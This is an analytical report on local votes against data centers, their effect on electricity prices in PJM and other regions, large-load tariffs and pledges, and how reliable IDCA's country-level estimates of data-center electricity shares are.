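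Hatfield's figure for Pew, at least 38 jurisdictions that voted to limit or ban data centers, is close to Ballotpedia's. Ballotpedia counted 41 measures in 38 places, since four were in Wilmington, Ohio, and 37 of those places voted against data centers. The small difference probably comes from how each source counted. "Limit or ban" slightly overstates the results, because the figure includes places that held only an advisory vote.

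Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Several of its towns, including Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, chose a cutoff of 25 MW (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The average site in the Harvard-led study drew 23 MW, which implies a capacity of 33 to 46 MW if sites use 50% to 70% of their capacity. A 25 MW limit would therefore exclude a typical hyperscale site but allow many ordinary commercial ones.

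Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio. Ballotpedia counts three, probably because it classifies a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

The margins in the advisory votes were large. *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda* (Miller, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed letting the city council approve data centers for AI, and 83.27% in Chouteau Township opposed future data center development. Those shares are higher than most national polls have found, but the places that voted were not a random sample. Citizen petitions had put 31 of the 38 measures in Ballotpedia's September count on the ballot, and petitions succeed where residents are already organized, often where a developer has proposed a project.

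This also limits what the votes can show about electricity. Data centers use some of the largest known shares of the electricity supply in Virginia and Oregon, but neither state was among the 13 with a ballot measure in 2026. Differences in state rules on citizen petitions may explain part of that. Still, if a high electricity share were enough to produce organized opposition, one would expect more of it in those two states' ballot records.

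Data centers also became an issue in races for office. Trapnell reported that Sherrod Brown won a US Senate seat in Ohio after making them central to his campaign and calling the incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers". Montminy also follows several recall elections over data center decisions. The ballot measures are clearer evidence of what voters wanted, because a candidate's win has many causes.

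### Janesville, Port Washington and Harwood

In February 2026, the city council in Janesville, Wisconsin, was considering a proposal from Viridian Partners for an 11-building, 800 MW data center campus at an estimated cost of $8 billion, according to Ballotpedia. The campus would have stood on a city-owned site where General Motors built cars until 2008, but the proposal had collapsed by the time the city voted on a ballot measure about the site. The measure, which passed with 62.82% of the vote in unofficial results, requires voter approval for any development there worth more than $450 million (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*).

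The rule would also apply to a factory. Business groups argued that it would make the site even harder to redevelop, since cleaning it up will already cost $30 million. The Metropolitan Milwaukee Association of Commerce said after the vote that a referendum adds uncertainty and can send investment elsewhere. Cathy Erdman, who campaigned for the measure, said it would make the local government more accountable on one of the city's most important sites. Both can be right, because a developer may well avoid a city where months of negotiation can end in a lost referendum, and some residents would accept that in exchange for having a say.

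In April, about two-thirds of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported a measure giving residents a vote on tax incentives for development. The measure did not stop the $15 billion Oracle campus that had prompted it, which was still under construction in November. Business groups sued to block the measure. In August, 87% of voters in the Wisconsin village of Wrightstown said in an advisory vote that they did not support data centers. Village leaders had held only preliminary discussions with a developer.

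Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception in November. Residents voted 325–105 against a measure requiring an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings backed by "substantial" evidence before the city could approve a large project (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

That headline overstates what the vote showed. The measure also covered other large developments, and it would not have affected the multibillion-dollar site that Applied Digital was already building. Mayor Blake Hankey objected that the reviews would have been too expensive for such a small city. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reported that supporters of the measure blamed its defeat on a campaign against it. With only 430 votes cast, the Harwood result is weak evidence that living next to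 a data center project makes people favor it, but it does show that voters don't support every restriction.

### The case for building data centers

Supporters usually start with jobs and tax revenue, and their case is strongest in places that have lost an employer. In her letter, Mills described the Jay project as the first real prospect for the mill site after earlier attempts had failed. By the letter's figures, the $550 million project would create only 100 permanent jobs, or one for every $5.5 million invested. The construction jobs would be temporary. But 100 well-paid jobs and the property tax from a project that size can matter a great deal to a small town.

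The tax argument for data centers depends on how much revenue a community keeps. A data center that pays full property tax could make a town much better off, but a long tax exemption might leave the town with little more than the jobs. Developers often ask for tax breaks, and many of the new restrictions address those rather than electricity. Port Washington's measure covers incentives, South Carolina's bill would restrict them, and Maine's draft rules would remove several. The November measure in Perry, Ohio, lets hyperscale developers seek certain tax incentives but requires them to give the community financial guarantees in return.

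Opponents of restrictions also argue that they send investment elsewhere. Ross Connolly of Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, said Mills's veto showed that Maine was "open for business" while states were competing for investment, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Some Republican lawmakers in Maine accused the bill's supporters of fearmongering and driving business out of the state. States do compete for investment, which is why a single town's ban has little effect on national construction. But this argument is weaker against residents who object to noise or water use, since they may be content for the project to go to another state.

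O'Leary has claimed that national organizations opposing data centers receive money from Chinese entities, but experts told Rogelberg that the opposition is organic and that there is little evidence of Chinese interference. Some supporters also argue that the United States needs the computing power to keep up with China in AI. That argument doesn't depend on O'Leary's claim, but it only supports building data centers somewhere in the country and doesn't give any particular town a reason to accept one.

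Local governments still approve large projects. Harwood's city council rezoned 320 acres of farmland for Applied Digital in September 2025, despite residents' worries about noise, water, traffic and electricity bills. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the failed review measure, said residents had been "blindsided" by how quickly the project moved. Stephanie Justice of Americans for Responsible Innovation described a similar complaint behind the successful ballot measures, that people were learning about data centers "way after the fact". Developers could address this complaint without giving up any project if they published their plans earlier. In Lewiston, the plans became public six days before the vote.

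## Whether data centers raise other customers' bills

In an August Pew survey, half of US adults said data centers are mostly bad for home energy costs. The evidence for this view is stronger in some places than in others. In the mid-Atlantic region, expected demand from data centers has added billions of dollars to the cost of keeping enough power plants available. But researchers who compared states over periods ending in 2024 or 2025 did not find that prices rose faster where demand grew faster or where data centers were concentrated. These results cover different years and different parts of the bill, so both can be correct.

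### How new demand changes a bill

A household's electricity bill pays for generation, long-distance transmission lines, and local distribution poles and wires. In some regions, the generation part includes separate costs for energy, which is the electricity itself, and capacity, which is a payment to power plants for promising to be available when demand is highest.

Two systems set these prices, often in the same state, as Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara (2026), in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, Columbia University's review of existing research, explain. State commissions regulate the monopoly parts, such as local distribution, by letting a utility recover its costs and earn a return on its investment:

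allowed revenue = (rate base × rate of return) + operating expenses

The rate base is the value of the utility's plants, lines and other equipment after depreciation. The commission then divides the total among households, businesses and industry. In competitive wholesale markets, the grid operator accepts the cheapest offers from power plants first. Every plant whose offer is accepted receives the price offered by the last plant needed to meet demand.

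New demand can push each part of the bill in either direction:

| Part of the bill | How new demand can lower it | How new demand can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Encourages investment in cheaper plants, if developers can build them in time | Brings costlier plants into use, which raises the price for every buyer |
| Capacity | Spreads the cost of plants that customers already pay for | Uses up spare plants and bids up the price of the rest |
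| Transmission | Spreads the cost of existing lines over more sales | Causes congestion and requires new lines |
| Distribution | Spreads the cost of existing local equipment | Requires new substations and connections |

Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year to run and sells 10 TWh a year, so the average price is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). A data center then asks for another 1 TWh a year.

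| Case | Yearly cost | Electricity sold | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | $1,000 million | 10 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| No added cost | $1,000 million | 11 TWh | 9.1 cents |
| $100 million a year of new plant | $1,100 million | 11 TWh | 10.0 cents |
| $200 million a year of new plant | $1,200 million | 11 TWh | 10.9 cents |
| $200 million of new plant, but the data center never opens | $1,200 million | 10 TWh | 12.0 cents |

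If the new supply costs $100 million, the average price stays the same, because each added kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, which was already the average. If the new supply costs less, the average price falls, and if it costs more, the average price rises.

At 10.9 cents, the data center in this example pays about $109 million a year for supply that cost $200 million to add. The other customers pay the remaining $91 million. If regulators charged the data center the full $200 million, everyone else would still pay 10 cents.

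In a wholesale market, other customers can pay more even if nobody builds anything. If the extra demand brings a more expensive plant into use and raises the market price by 0.4 cents per kWh, existing customers pay $40 million more for the same 10 TWh.

Data centers' steady electricity use should help keep average costs down. Their average demand is 75% to 90% of their peak, according to Spencer and Singh in *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, the full version of the IEA's 2026 report. Repaying the cost of plants and lines makes up 40% to 60% of the cost of a power system, and a customer who uses them around the clock spreads that cost over more electricity. However, data centers often reserve much larger grid connections than they use, especially in their first years. A utility that builds for the full reservation may add equipment that stands partly idle.

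### What comparisons between states have found

From 2019 to 2024, states where electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases, and inflation-adjusted prices fell in some of them, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues. They think this happened mainly because most utility spending went to refurbishing existing lines and equipment. Utilities would have done this work anyway, so higher sales spread its cost over more kilowatt-hours.

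Spencer and Singh compared changes in electricity prices and demand over the same years in US states, European Union countries, Japan, Korea and Singapore, and found only a weak relationship between the two. They did not control for fuel prices, taxes or subsidies, and high prices may themselves have reduced demand in Europe.

Both comparisons cover all electricity demand. USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026) instead compared each state's data center capacity with the change in its residential electricity prices between December 2022 and December 2025, and found no statistically significant relationship. Prices in Texas and Virginia, which together have about 41% of the country's data center capacity, rose less than in the average state.

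That result is good evidence against a large effect in every state with many data centers, but weaker evidence that data centers had no effect, because several states can share one wholesale market. The three largest increases were in Washington, D.C., New Jersey and Maine. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for the first two, also serves Virginia. Data centers in Virginia could therefore raise prices in New Jersey, and comparing the two states would miss that effect. Maine is outside PJM and has had high storm and grid costs.

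If companies prefer to build in states with spare power plants, slow price growth could also be a reason data centers came to a state rather than a result of their arrival. The comparison used megawatts of capacity, which is a poor measure of how heavily data centers load each state's grid, because a thousand megawatts is a much larger addition in Oregon than in Texas.

Studies of smaller areas are less reassuring. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis that compared wholesale prices near data centers with prices more than 150 miles away, and found that being close to data centers was associated with local price increases of up to 20%. These were prices at points on the grid, which include the cost of congested lines. A 20% increase in them would raise a household bill by a much smaller percentage. Data centers may also cluster in places where the grid was already busy.

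Another study in the review estimated that hyperscale data centers in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi either have no effect on other customers' rates or pay more than they cost to serve. It estimated the surplus from a typical 100 MW site at about $3.4 million in 2025 and projected $6.1 million by 2030. The 2025 surplus is about half a cent per kilowatt-hour if the site draws 80 MW on average.

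For the California utility PG&E, the study estimated that each gigawatt of new data centers could lower household bills by 1% to 2%. PG&E has 10 GW of proposed data centers, which would imply a reduction of more than 10%. That larger figure is doubtful because it requires developers to build every project, and because the first few gigawatts would use up some of the spare grid capacity that makes the savings possible. The savings also depend on regulators making data centers pay for their own grid upgrades.

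Google.org, the philanthropic arm of Google, which builds data centers, supported the Columbia review. The review still includes much evidence unfavorable to data centers, and its account of past prices agrees with the IEA's.

### The capacity auctions in PJM

PJM runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It holds capacity auctions, usually well before the year it will need the power plants. PJM aims to buy a target level of reserves at the lowest cost, according to its *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). It pays the same price for all the capacity it buys in a zone, in dollars per megawatt for each day of the delivery year, which runs from June to May.

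PJM's capacity price rose more than elevenfold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2028/29. The prices below come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), published by New Jersey. The demand figures come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that checks PJM's markets for problems.

| Delivery year | Capacity price per MW-day | Data center demand in PJM's forecast |
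|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7.9 GW |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21.5 GW |

The last three prices would have been higher without a temporary cap. Monitoring Analytics (2026) estimated that the cap saved customers about $3.2 billion in the auction for 2026/27 alone. PJM (2026) explained that the latest price fell slightly because the cap came down, so the decrease doesn't mean that supply had become more plentiful.

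Monitoring Analytics estimates the effect of data centers by comparing each auction's actual result with what it would have been if PJM's forecast had included no data centers. For 2027/28, including them raised total capacity charges from $9.9 billion to $16.4 billion. The $6.5 billion increase was 40% of the final total. For 2028/29, the estimated effect was $6.3 billion, or 38% of $16.4 billion. Over the four auctions since the price jumped, the estimated effect was $29.4 billion, or 46% of all capacity charges.

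A moderate increase in demand can have such a large effect because the higher price applies to all the capacity PJM buys. In the latest auction it bought 138,318 MW:

138,318 MW × $325 × 365 days = $16.4 billion

By the same arithmetic, if 21.5 GW of data centers were all running by 2028, they would pay about $2.5 billion for their own capacity. The rest of the $6.3 billion, very roughly $3.8 billion, would be the added cost to everyone else. The split is approximate because PJM adjusts demand for reserves before it assigns costs. If the data centers don't arrive, existing customers will pay for much of the capacity that PJM bought for those data centers.

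This is a real possibility, because about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion cost for 2027/28 was, according to Utility Dive, for data centers that developers had not yet built.

Customers have not yet paid the full $29.4 billion. About $12.8 billion of it is for delivery years that begin in June 2027 or later. PJM points out that some utilities own power plants or have private contracts for capacity, so their customers do not pay the auction price for all the capacity they use.

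Monitoring Analytics found that wholesale electricity in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026 and would have cost $103.40 if data centers had not affected the capacity auctions. The difference is $11.11, or 1.1 cents per kWh. A household using 800 kWh a month would pay about $9 more if its supplier passed on the full amount, which is close to the $10 increase that halved support for a local data center in POLITICO's poll. Through July the difference was slightly smaller, at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive (2026).

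Those estimates leave out any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices, so their total effect could be larger. But they are only part of the reason that wholesale electricity became more expensive in 2026:

| Part of PJM's wholesale cost per megawatt-hour | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
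| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Energy accounted for 61% of the increase in total wholesale cost. Much of that came from January 2026, when energy averaged $155, compared with about $52 from February to June. Data centers' $11.11 effect on capacity costs explains at most 29% of the increase, even if all of it was new in 2026.

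### The dispute over what caused PJM's high prices

Some analysts blame PJM's rules more than data centers for higher bills. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reconstructed the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. They estimate that errors in that model cost PJM's residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells data on power plants and data centers, so its clients may include companies with a stake in whether data centers are blamed.

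The IEA partly supports this view. Spencer and Singh list several supply-side problems, including long waits for new power plants to connect and a rule change that reduced how much capacity some gas plants could sell. They also report that Monitoring Analytics itself criticized PJM for introducing its new market design before fully testing it.

Data centers and PJM's rules can both be responsible for the same dollars, because the added demand would have cost little if supply had been plentiful, and the rule changes would have mattered less if demand had stayed flat. Subtracting SemiAnalysis's $12 billion from the monitor's $29.4 billion therefore would not give data centers' share. The monitor estimated how much less the auctions would have cost without data centers if everything else had been the same. But without the prospect of new demand, some owners might have closed old plants, in which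 case prices would have fallen less than the estimate implies.

High prices should eventually attract new power plants, but so far customers are paying more without getting much additional supply. Only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity cleared the latest auction, while the forecast of peak demand rose by about 2,000 MW, Power Magazine reported. New Jersey's investigation found that investors hesitate because they can't tell how much data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules.

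Utilities are now lowering their forecasts for large customers. In July, PJM's board proposed buying extra supply through a separate "backstop" auction and reducing data centers' power use when the grid is short (Howland 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). The initial target was 6,800 MW, but by November the purchase could be as small as 630 MW because of the lower forecasts, according to Jefferies analysts cited in Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

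The market monitor and state advocates for electricity customers then asked PJM to delay its December capacity auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The lower forecasts strengthen their case, but reliability would suffer if PJM left out data centers that did open and nobody bought capacity for them separately.

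### Why past prices and recent auctions point in different directions

Studies of past years mostly cover the period before the first high auction prices took effect in June 2025. A comparison of 2019 with 2024 includes no months with those prices, and only seven of the 36 months that USAFacts studied had them.

The cost of adding supply has also risen. When a grid has spare plants and lines, adding a customer works like the second row of the worked example, where the price falls to 9.1 cents. Once the spare capacity is gone, serving each new customer requires building plants and lines at today's prices, as in the case that ends at 10.9 cents. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute the higher cost of new supply partly to more expensive equipment and expiring tax credits. Building a data center can take one or two years, but connecting new generation takes five years on average.

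Prices in capacity auctions also reflect expected demand, while studies of past prices cover only demand that has already appeared. Capacity prices therefore rise before the data centers open. If the data centers open as planned, they will help pay for the grid and may bring average costs back down.

Texas shows that fast growth does not have to lead to higher prices. It has no capacity market, but traders can agree now on a price for electricity delivered years later. Spencer and Singh found that in March 2026 those prices were fairly flat through 2030, apart from seasonal swings. Traders apparently expected new solar, wind and battery projects to keep up with demand. They may also have doubted that all the proposed data centers would open, so the flat prices do not prove that Texas could supply them all cheaply.

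Data centers' effect on bills can vary widely by region, even if their national share of electricity use stays the same. They could use well over 5% of a region's electricity without raising prices if the region has spare capacity. In a region short of power plants, prices could rise before new data centers open.

### Other reasons bills are rising

US electricity rates across all types of customers rose 2.6% more than inflation from 2024 to 2025, and in 2025 they were about 3% above their 2019 level after adjusting for inflation. Utility Dive took these figures from Berkeley Lab's 2026 data update, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers*. Residential rates have risen the most since 2019, by 33% before adjusting for inflation, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

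According to USAFacts, Berkeley Lab's researchers found that retail electricity prices rose between 2019 and 2025 mainly because of utilities' spending on the grid, mostly to replace old equipment and make the grid more resilient. Natural gas prices, storms, wildfires and state energy policies also contributed. But the researchers also found that PJM's capacity auctions had raised retail prices in some northeastern states, particularly Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

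Annual spending on local distribution grew 160% between 2003 and 2023, to $50.9 billion. About 70% of transmission lines and power transformers are at least 25 years old. In 2025 investor-owned utilities asked regulators for a record $18.2 billion in rate increases, more than twice the 2019 amount. Some of that request was for plants to meet new demand, so grid spending and data centers overlap somewhat as causes of higher bills.

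Most of the estimates below come from Rivera Rivota and colleagues. The PJM figure is a wholesale cost, and the others are effects on retail prices.

| Cause | Place | Estimated effect per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire costs | California | About 4 cents |
| Rooftop solar payments | California | Up to 2.5 cents |
| Damage from the 2024 hurricanes | Florida | 1.2 to 3.2 cents |
| Data centers, through capacity prices | PJM, first half of 2026 | 1.1 cents |
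| State solar requirements | States that have them | 0.25 cents on average |

Wildfires have cost Californians more than three times as much per kilowatt-hour as data centers cost PJM's customers in early 2026. In Maine, the average Central Maine Power customer pays about $20 a month for recovery from the 2024 winter storms, around twice the $9 that data centers cost the example household in PJM. The data center cost is still substantial and, unlike the cost of storm repairs, could grow quickly.

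Natural gas affects bills almost everywhere because it supplies about 43% of US electricity and gas plants often set the wholesale price. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) attributes the volatile gas prices of 2021 to 2025 to extreme weather and growing exports of liquefied natural gas. Rhodium expects exports to keep growing through 2030, which would expose US customers more to prices abroad. It also expects spending on power lines to stay high because of new demand, aging equipment and the need for a more resilient grid.

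### Large-load tariffs and special contracts

Regulators can protect other customers by charging data centers for the costs they cause. The usual tool is a large-load tariff, a set of prices and contract terms for very big electricity users. It often includes a minimum payment, a multiyear commitment and a fee for leaving early.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million a year on infrastructure for a data center and plans to recover it by charging 20 cents for each of the expected 1 billion kWh. If the data center uses only half that amount, it pays $100 million, and other customers must cover the rest. Requiring the data center to pay for at least 80% of its expected usage would raise its bill to $160 million and leave $40 million for the others. An exit fee similarly protects other customers if the data center closes early.

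Several states have acted, but at different speeds:

| State | Measure | Status in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Separate rates for customers above 25 MW that use power steadily, with minimum payments and exit fees | Approved; starts in January 2027 |
| Ohio | Large customers pay the full cost of building out the grid for them | In force, according to USAFacts |
| Oregon | Utilities must charge data centers a different rate from other industries | Law |
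| Delaware | Pause on connections above 25 MW while regulators write a tariff | Pause announced in October 2025 |

It is too early to know how much these rules have saved households. Virginia's have not started, and a fair test would need several years of bills from similar utilities with and without a tariff. The worked example shows why the rules should help, but a minimum payment set too low would leave much of the risk with other customers. Regulators may also find it hard to show which data center made a new power plant or transmission line necessary.

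Some costs also fall outside state tariffs. Customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission projects to connect data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite. Federal regulators oversee transmission charges, while state commissions oversee retail rates. The analysis suggests that utilities can use this split in oversight to spread the cost over everyone's bills.

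The review also summarizes a report that accuses utilities of favoring data centers over households. Utilities earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to build more and to describe new lines as improvements for everybody. They also sign confidential contracts with technology companies, some at a discount. If a contract price is below the cost of serving the data center, other customers make up the difference. The incentive is plausible, but the secrecy makes it hard to establish how often this happens. The study that found a surplus from data centers covered only four states, so there could be a surplus at some utilities and a shortfall at others.

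A state tariff can charge a data center for the capacity it uses, but it can't stop the data center's demand from raising the auction price of everyone else's capacity, which is the main cost in PJM. Monitoring Analytics therefore wants PJM to move data centers out of the main auction and buy their capacity in a separate one. Data centers would then pay the high price of scarce supply themselves. This would address the problem more directly than a tariff, but it would work only if data centers brought in new plants. If they only outbid others for existing plants, the main auction would have less supply.

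Members of Congress have proposed national rules. The GRID Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would stop facilities above 20 MW from connecting to the grid unless they show they would not raise other customers' prices. The Power for the People Act would encourage separate rates for data centers and require them to pay for the grid upgrades they need.

### Company promises

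The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House published in March 2026, covers Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The companies are expected to build, bring or buy the new generation they need, pay for grid upgrades, and keep paying for that equipment even if they use less power than planned. In the worked example, a company that kept this promise would pay the full $200 million whether or not its data center opened.

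Rivera Rivota and colleagues found that the pledge has no penalties and no specific way to hold companies to account. It relies on later negotiations with utilities and state regulators. A promise that becomes part of a public tariff or contract is therefore worth more to customers than the pledge alone.

Some parts of the pledge are easier to verify than others. A regulator can check whether a company paid for a substation, but it is much harder to establish whether the company paid for its effect on wholesale prices, because that cost is spread over millions of bills and measuring it requires an estimate of what prices would otherwise have been. None of these sources reports evidence that the pledge has lowered bills.

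### On-site generation and flexible use

A data center that generates its own power can avoid adding to demand on the grid. If it uses a new plant of its own and never connects to the grid, other customers pay nothing for its lines or capacity. But a site that already uses the grid can shift costs to other customers by leaving. In the example, if half of the grid's $1,000 million in costs is fixed and a customer using 1 of the 10 TWh leaves, costs fall by only $50 million. The remaining customers then pay $950 million for 9 TWh, or 10.6 cents per kWh, up from 10 cents.

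A data center that moves in next to an existing power plant and uses its output can be worse for other customers, who lose that supply and may have to buy from a costlier plant. Federal regulators have ordered PJM to write clear rules for such arrangements. Under the order, the plant owner or the technology company must pay for any transmission upgrades needed before the plant stops serving the grid.

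On-site power is also expensive to make reliable. Spencer and Singh estimate that developers must build 30% to 70% more gas generation than the data center needs, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in demand. Only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks by satellite had begun land clearing or construction. Most developers still prefer a grid connection, and if a data center with its own power keeps one as a backup, the utility could have to maintain equipment the data center rarely uses.

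Grids need enough power plants and lines to meet peak demand, so a data center that cuts its grid use for a few hours at the peak can avoid much of the cost of adding more. The IEA estimated that existing power systems could accommodate all the data center capacity it expects through 2035 if the sites could reduce their grid use for 0.1% to 1% of the year (about 9 to 88 hours). Data centers could do this by running on batteries or generators, reducing cooling or postponing some computing.

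In January 2026, PJM announced a faster connection process for data centers that bring new generation, while others may have to reduce their use of grid power in emergencies. It is uncertain whether many will agree to interruptions. Electricity costs a data center much less than its chips, so an operator loses more by leaving the chips idle than it saves on power. Spencer and Singh think a faster grid connection would appeal to operators more than a payment for using less power.

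## Does opposition begin at 5%? Comparing countries

Other countries' experience does not support a fixed threshold of 5%. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when data centers used about 2.4% of Dutch electricity. Ireland's regulator did not restrict connections until data centers used 14% of the country's electricity. Singapore's government paused new building at 5.3%, close to IDCA's threshold, but did not mention public opposition among its reasons. In all three places, officials cited demands on land, water or the grid.

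### What IDCA says happens at 5%

IDCA's 5% threshold covers two changes: a significant rise in public opposition and a move by governments from incentives to regulation.

IDCA supports the claim by comparing countries. It says data centers use more than 9% of electricity in Singapore, the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland, and are causing "political and societal angst" there. It says the same angst is present in Ireland, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia and the UK, which it describes as approaching 9%. For the United States, at 6%, it cites community pushback in several regions and multi-year waits for power in Northern Virginia, Texas, California and much of the Midwest.

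That comparison doesn't give the date when opposition began in any country, so it can't show whether opposition started at 5% or at some other share. A test of the threshold would also need countries just below 5%, to see whether they have less opposition. Waits for power are weak evidence of opposition, since a developer can wait years for a substation even in a town that welcomes the project.

IDCA thinks serious opposition starts when data centers use 5% of a country's electricity, and that growth stalls at roughly 6.25%. The second figure comes from a model of an ideal country, in which data centers use 6.25% of the electricity and a strong grid gets 95% of its power from renewable sources. Computer Weekly describes 6.25% as an effective cap for developed nations, the level at which IDCA found a very strong correlation between data centers' consumption and canceled or delayed projects.

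IDCA also seems to use 6.25% to calculate how much room each country has left. Its figures for Japan are 1.7 GW of data centers, a share of 1.5% and 5.5 GW of remaining "headroom". The numbers fit together like this:

- 1.7 GW ÷ 1.5% = 113 GW of average electricity use in Japan
- 113 GW × 6.25% = 7.1 GW allowed for data centers
- 7.1 GW − 1.7 GW = 5.4 GW of headroom

By the same calculation, US data centers have almost no room to grow before they reach 6.25%. Average US consumption in 2025 was about 479 GW, and 6.25% of that is 29.9 GW, 0.7 GW more than IDCA says data centers already draw. At 17% annual growth, data centers would use up that 0.7 GW in about two months. Developers have kept building, so 6.25% is not a physical or legal cap.

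In July, Roger Strukhoff, IDCA's research chief, described a third figure, 6%, as a risky threshold for developers, according to Storrow. IDCA's estimates of several countries' shares are uncertain by much more than a percentage point, so the differences between 5%, 6% and 6.25% mean little.

### How reliable the country shares are

Computer Weekly's account gives two figures for data centers' share of electricity in both Germany (9.5% and 6.1%) and the UK (5.8% and 3.6%). In each country, the higher figure matches the gigawatts IDCA reports. Germany's 5.5 GW is about 48 TWh a year, which is 9.5% of 507 TWh, close to Germany's total consumption. If 48 TWh were 6.1%, Germany would have to use about 790 TWh.

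The lower shares must therefore come from smaller estimates of data center use. Those estimates might leave out small companies' server rooms, which IDCA says raise its German figure. In that case, the US share should be lower in the second list too, but it is 6% in both lists.

The figures for Lithuania and Switzerland are also inconsistent. IDCA's text puts Lithuania at nearly 9%, but Computer Weekly's ranking of IDCA's figures lists it at 11.1%. The text puts Switzerland above 9%, but the country is missing from the top of the ranking.

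National statistics provide a better check. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) found that data centers used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, nearly three times IDCA's 8.2%, which matches the Irish share for 2018. CSO has to identify data centers itself, from operators' names, industry reports and lists of very large customers, but any site it missed would make the true share higher than 23%.

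Elsewhere, IDCA's estimates tend to be high. Data centers used 4.6% of Dutch electricity in 2024, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Data centres consume 4.6 percent of the Netherlands’ electricity*. IDCA's figure is 9.7%. The Dutch agency leaves out data centers that universities, hospitals and other organizations run for themselves, but those would have to use about as much electricity as the country's 200 or so dedicated data centers to account for the difference. *Grids for data centres*, by the energy think tank Ember, gives the Netherlands 7% for 2024, and Germany and the UK about 4% each. The UK government's estimate in early 2025 was lower, at 2.5%.

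Singapore's last official shares come from its communications ministry, MCI (2021), which reported that data centers used 5.3% of the country's electricity in 2019 and about 7% in 2020. The ministry's successor, MDDI (2026), reports that data center capacity now exceeds 1.4 GW. If those sites use 50% to 70% of their capacity on average, they consume 6 to 9 TWh a year, or 12% to 17% of the country's 2019 total. For IDCA's 19.5% to be right, they would have to use at least 83% of their capacity on average.

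| Country | IDCA's share | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 19.5% | About 7% in 2020 (MCI); perhaps 12–17% now |
| Netherlands | 9.7% | 4.6% (Statistics Netherlands) or 7% (Ember) in 2024 |
| Germany | 9.5% or 6.1% | 4% in 2024 (Ember) |
| Ireland | 8.2% | 23% in 2025 (CSO) |
| United States | 6% | 5–6% in 2025 |
| UK | 5.8% or 3.6% | 4% in 2024 (Ember); 2.5% in early 2025 (UK government) |

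Some of these gaps come from different dates and definitions. Ember estimated that European data centers used 96 TWh in 2024, while IDCA's figure of 18.5 GW for Europe works out to about 162 TWh a year. Two years of growth would account for part of the difference, and small server rooms for some of the rest.

The errors matter because they move countries across the 5% threshold. If Ember is right about Germany and the UK, both were below 5% in 2024, and the angst IDCA reports there would be evidence of opposition starting before the threshold. Ireland is far above 5%, not a few points above it as in IDCA's figures, so it provides little evidence about what happens at that level.

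### Ireland's restrictions came at 14%

Data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity reached 5% in 2015, when they used 1,240 of 24,600 gigawatt-hours. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission grid, introduced its first policy on data center connections in June 2019, according to DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). By then the share was about 9%.

The main restriction followed on 23 November 2021, when the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the Irish energy regulator, told grid companies to apply new criteria to data centers. One criterion was whether a site was in a part of the country where the grid was already constrained (Oireachtas (2024), a record from the Irish parliament). EirGrid had advised CRU about constraints on the network and the security of the electricity supply. Data centers used 14% of Ireland's electricity that year.

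CRU said that a moratorium would be inappropriate and against government policy. But companies could get a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system, and the law firm William Fry concluded that this was a "de facto" moratorium. The rules were stricter around Dublin, where EirGrid said new data centers would have to wait until 2028, according to the broadcaster RTÉ. Although data centers used 14% of Ireland's electricity, part of the state still defended the industry's growth. The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign investors, contacted EirGrid to raise concerns about the policy.

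Data centers' electricity consumption rose by 91% between 2021 and 2025 despite the restrictions, probably because operators filled sites that already had connections. Growth slowed from 31% in 2022 to 10% in 2025.

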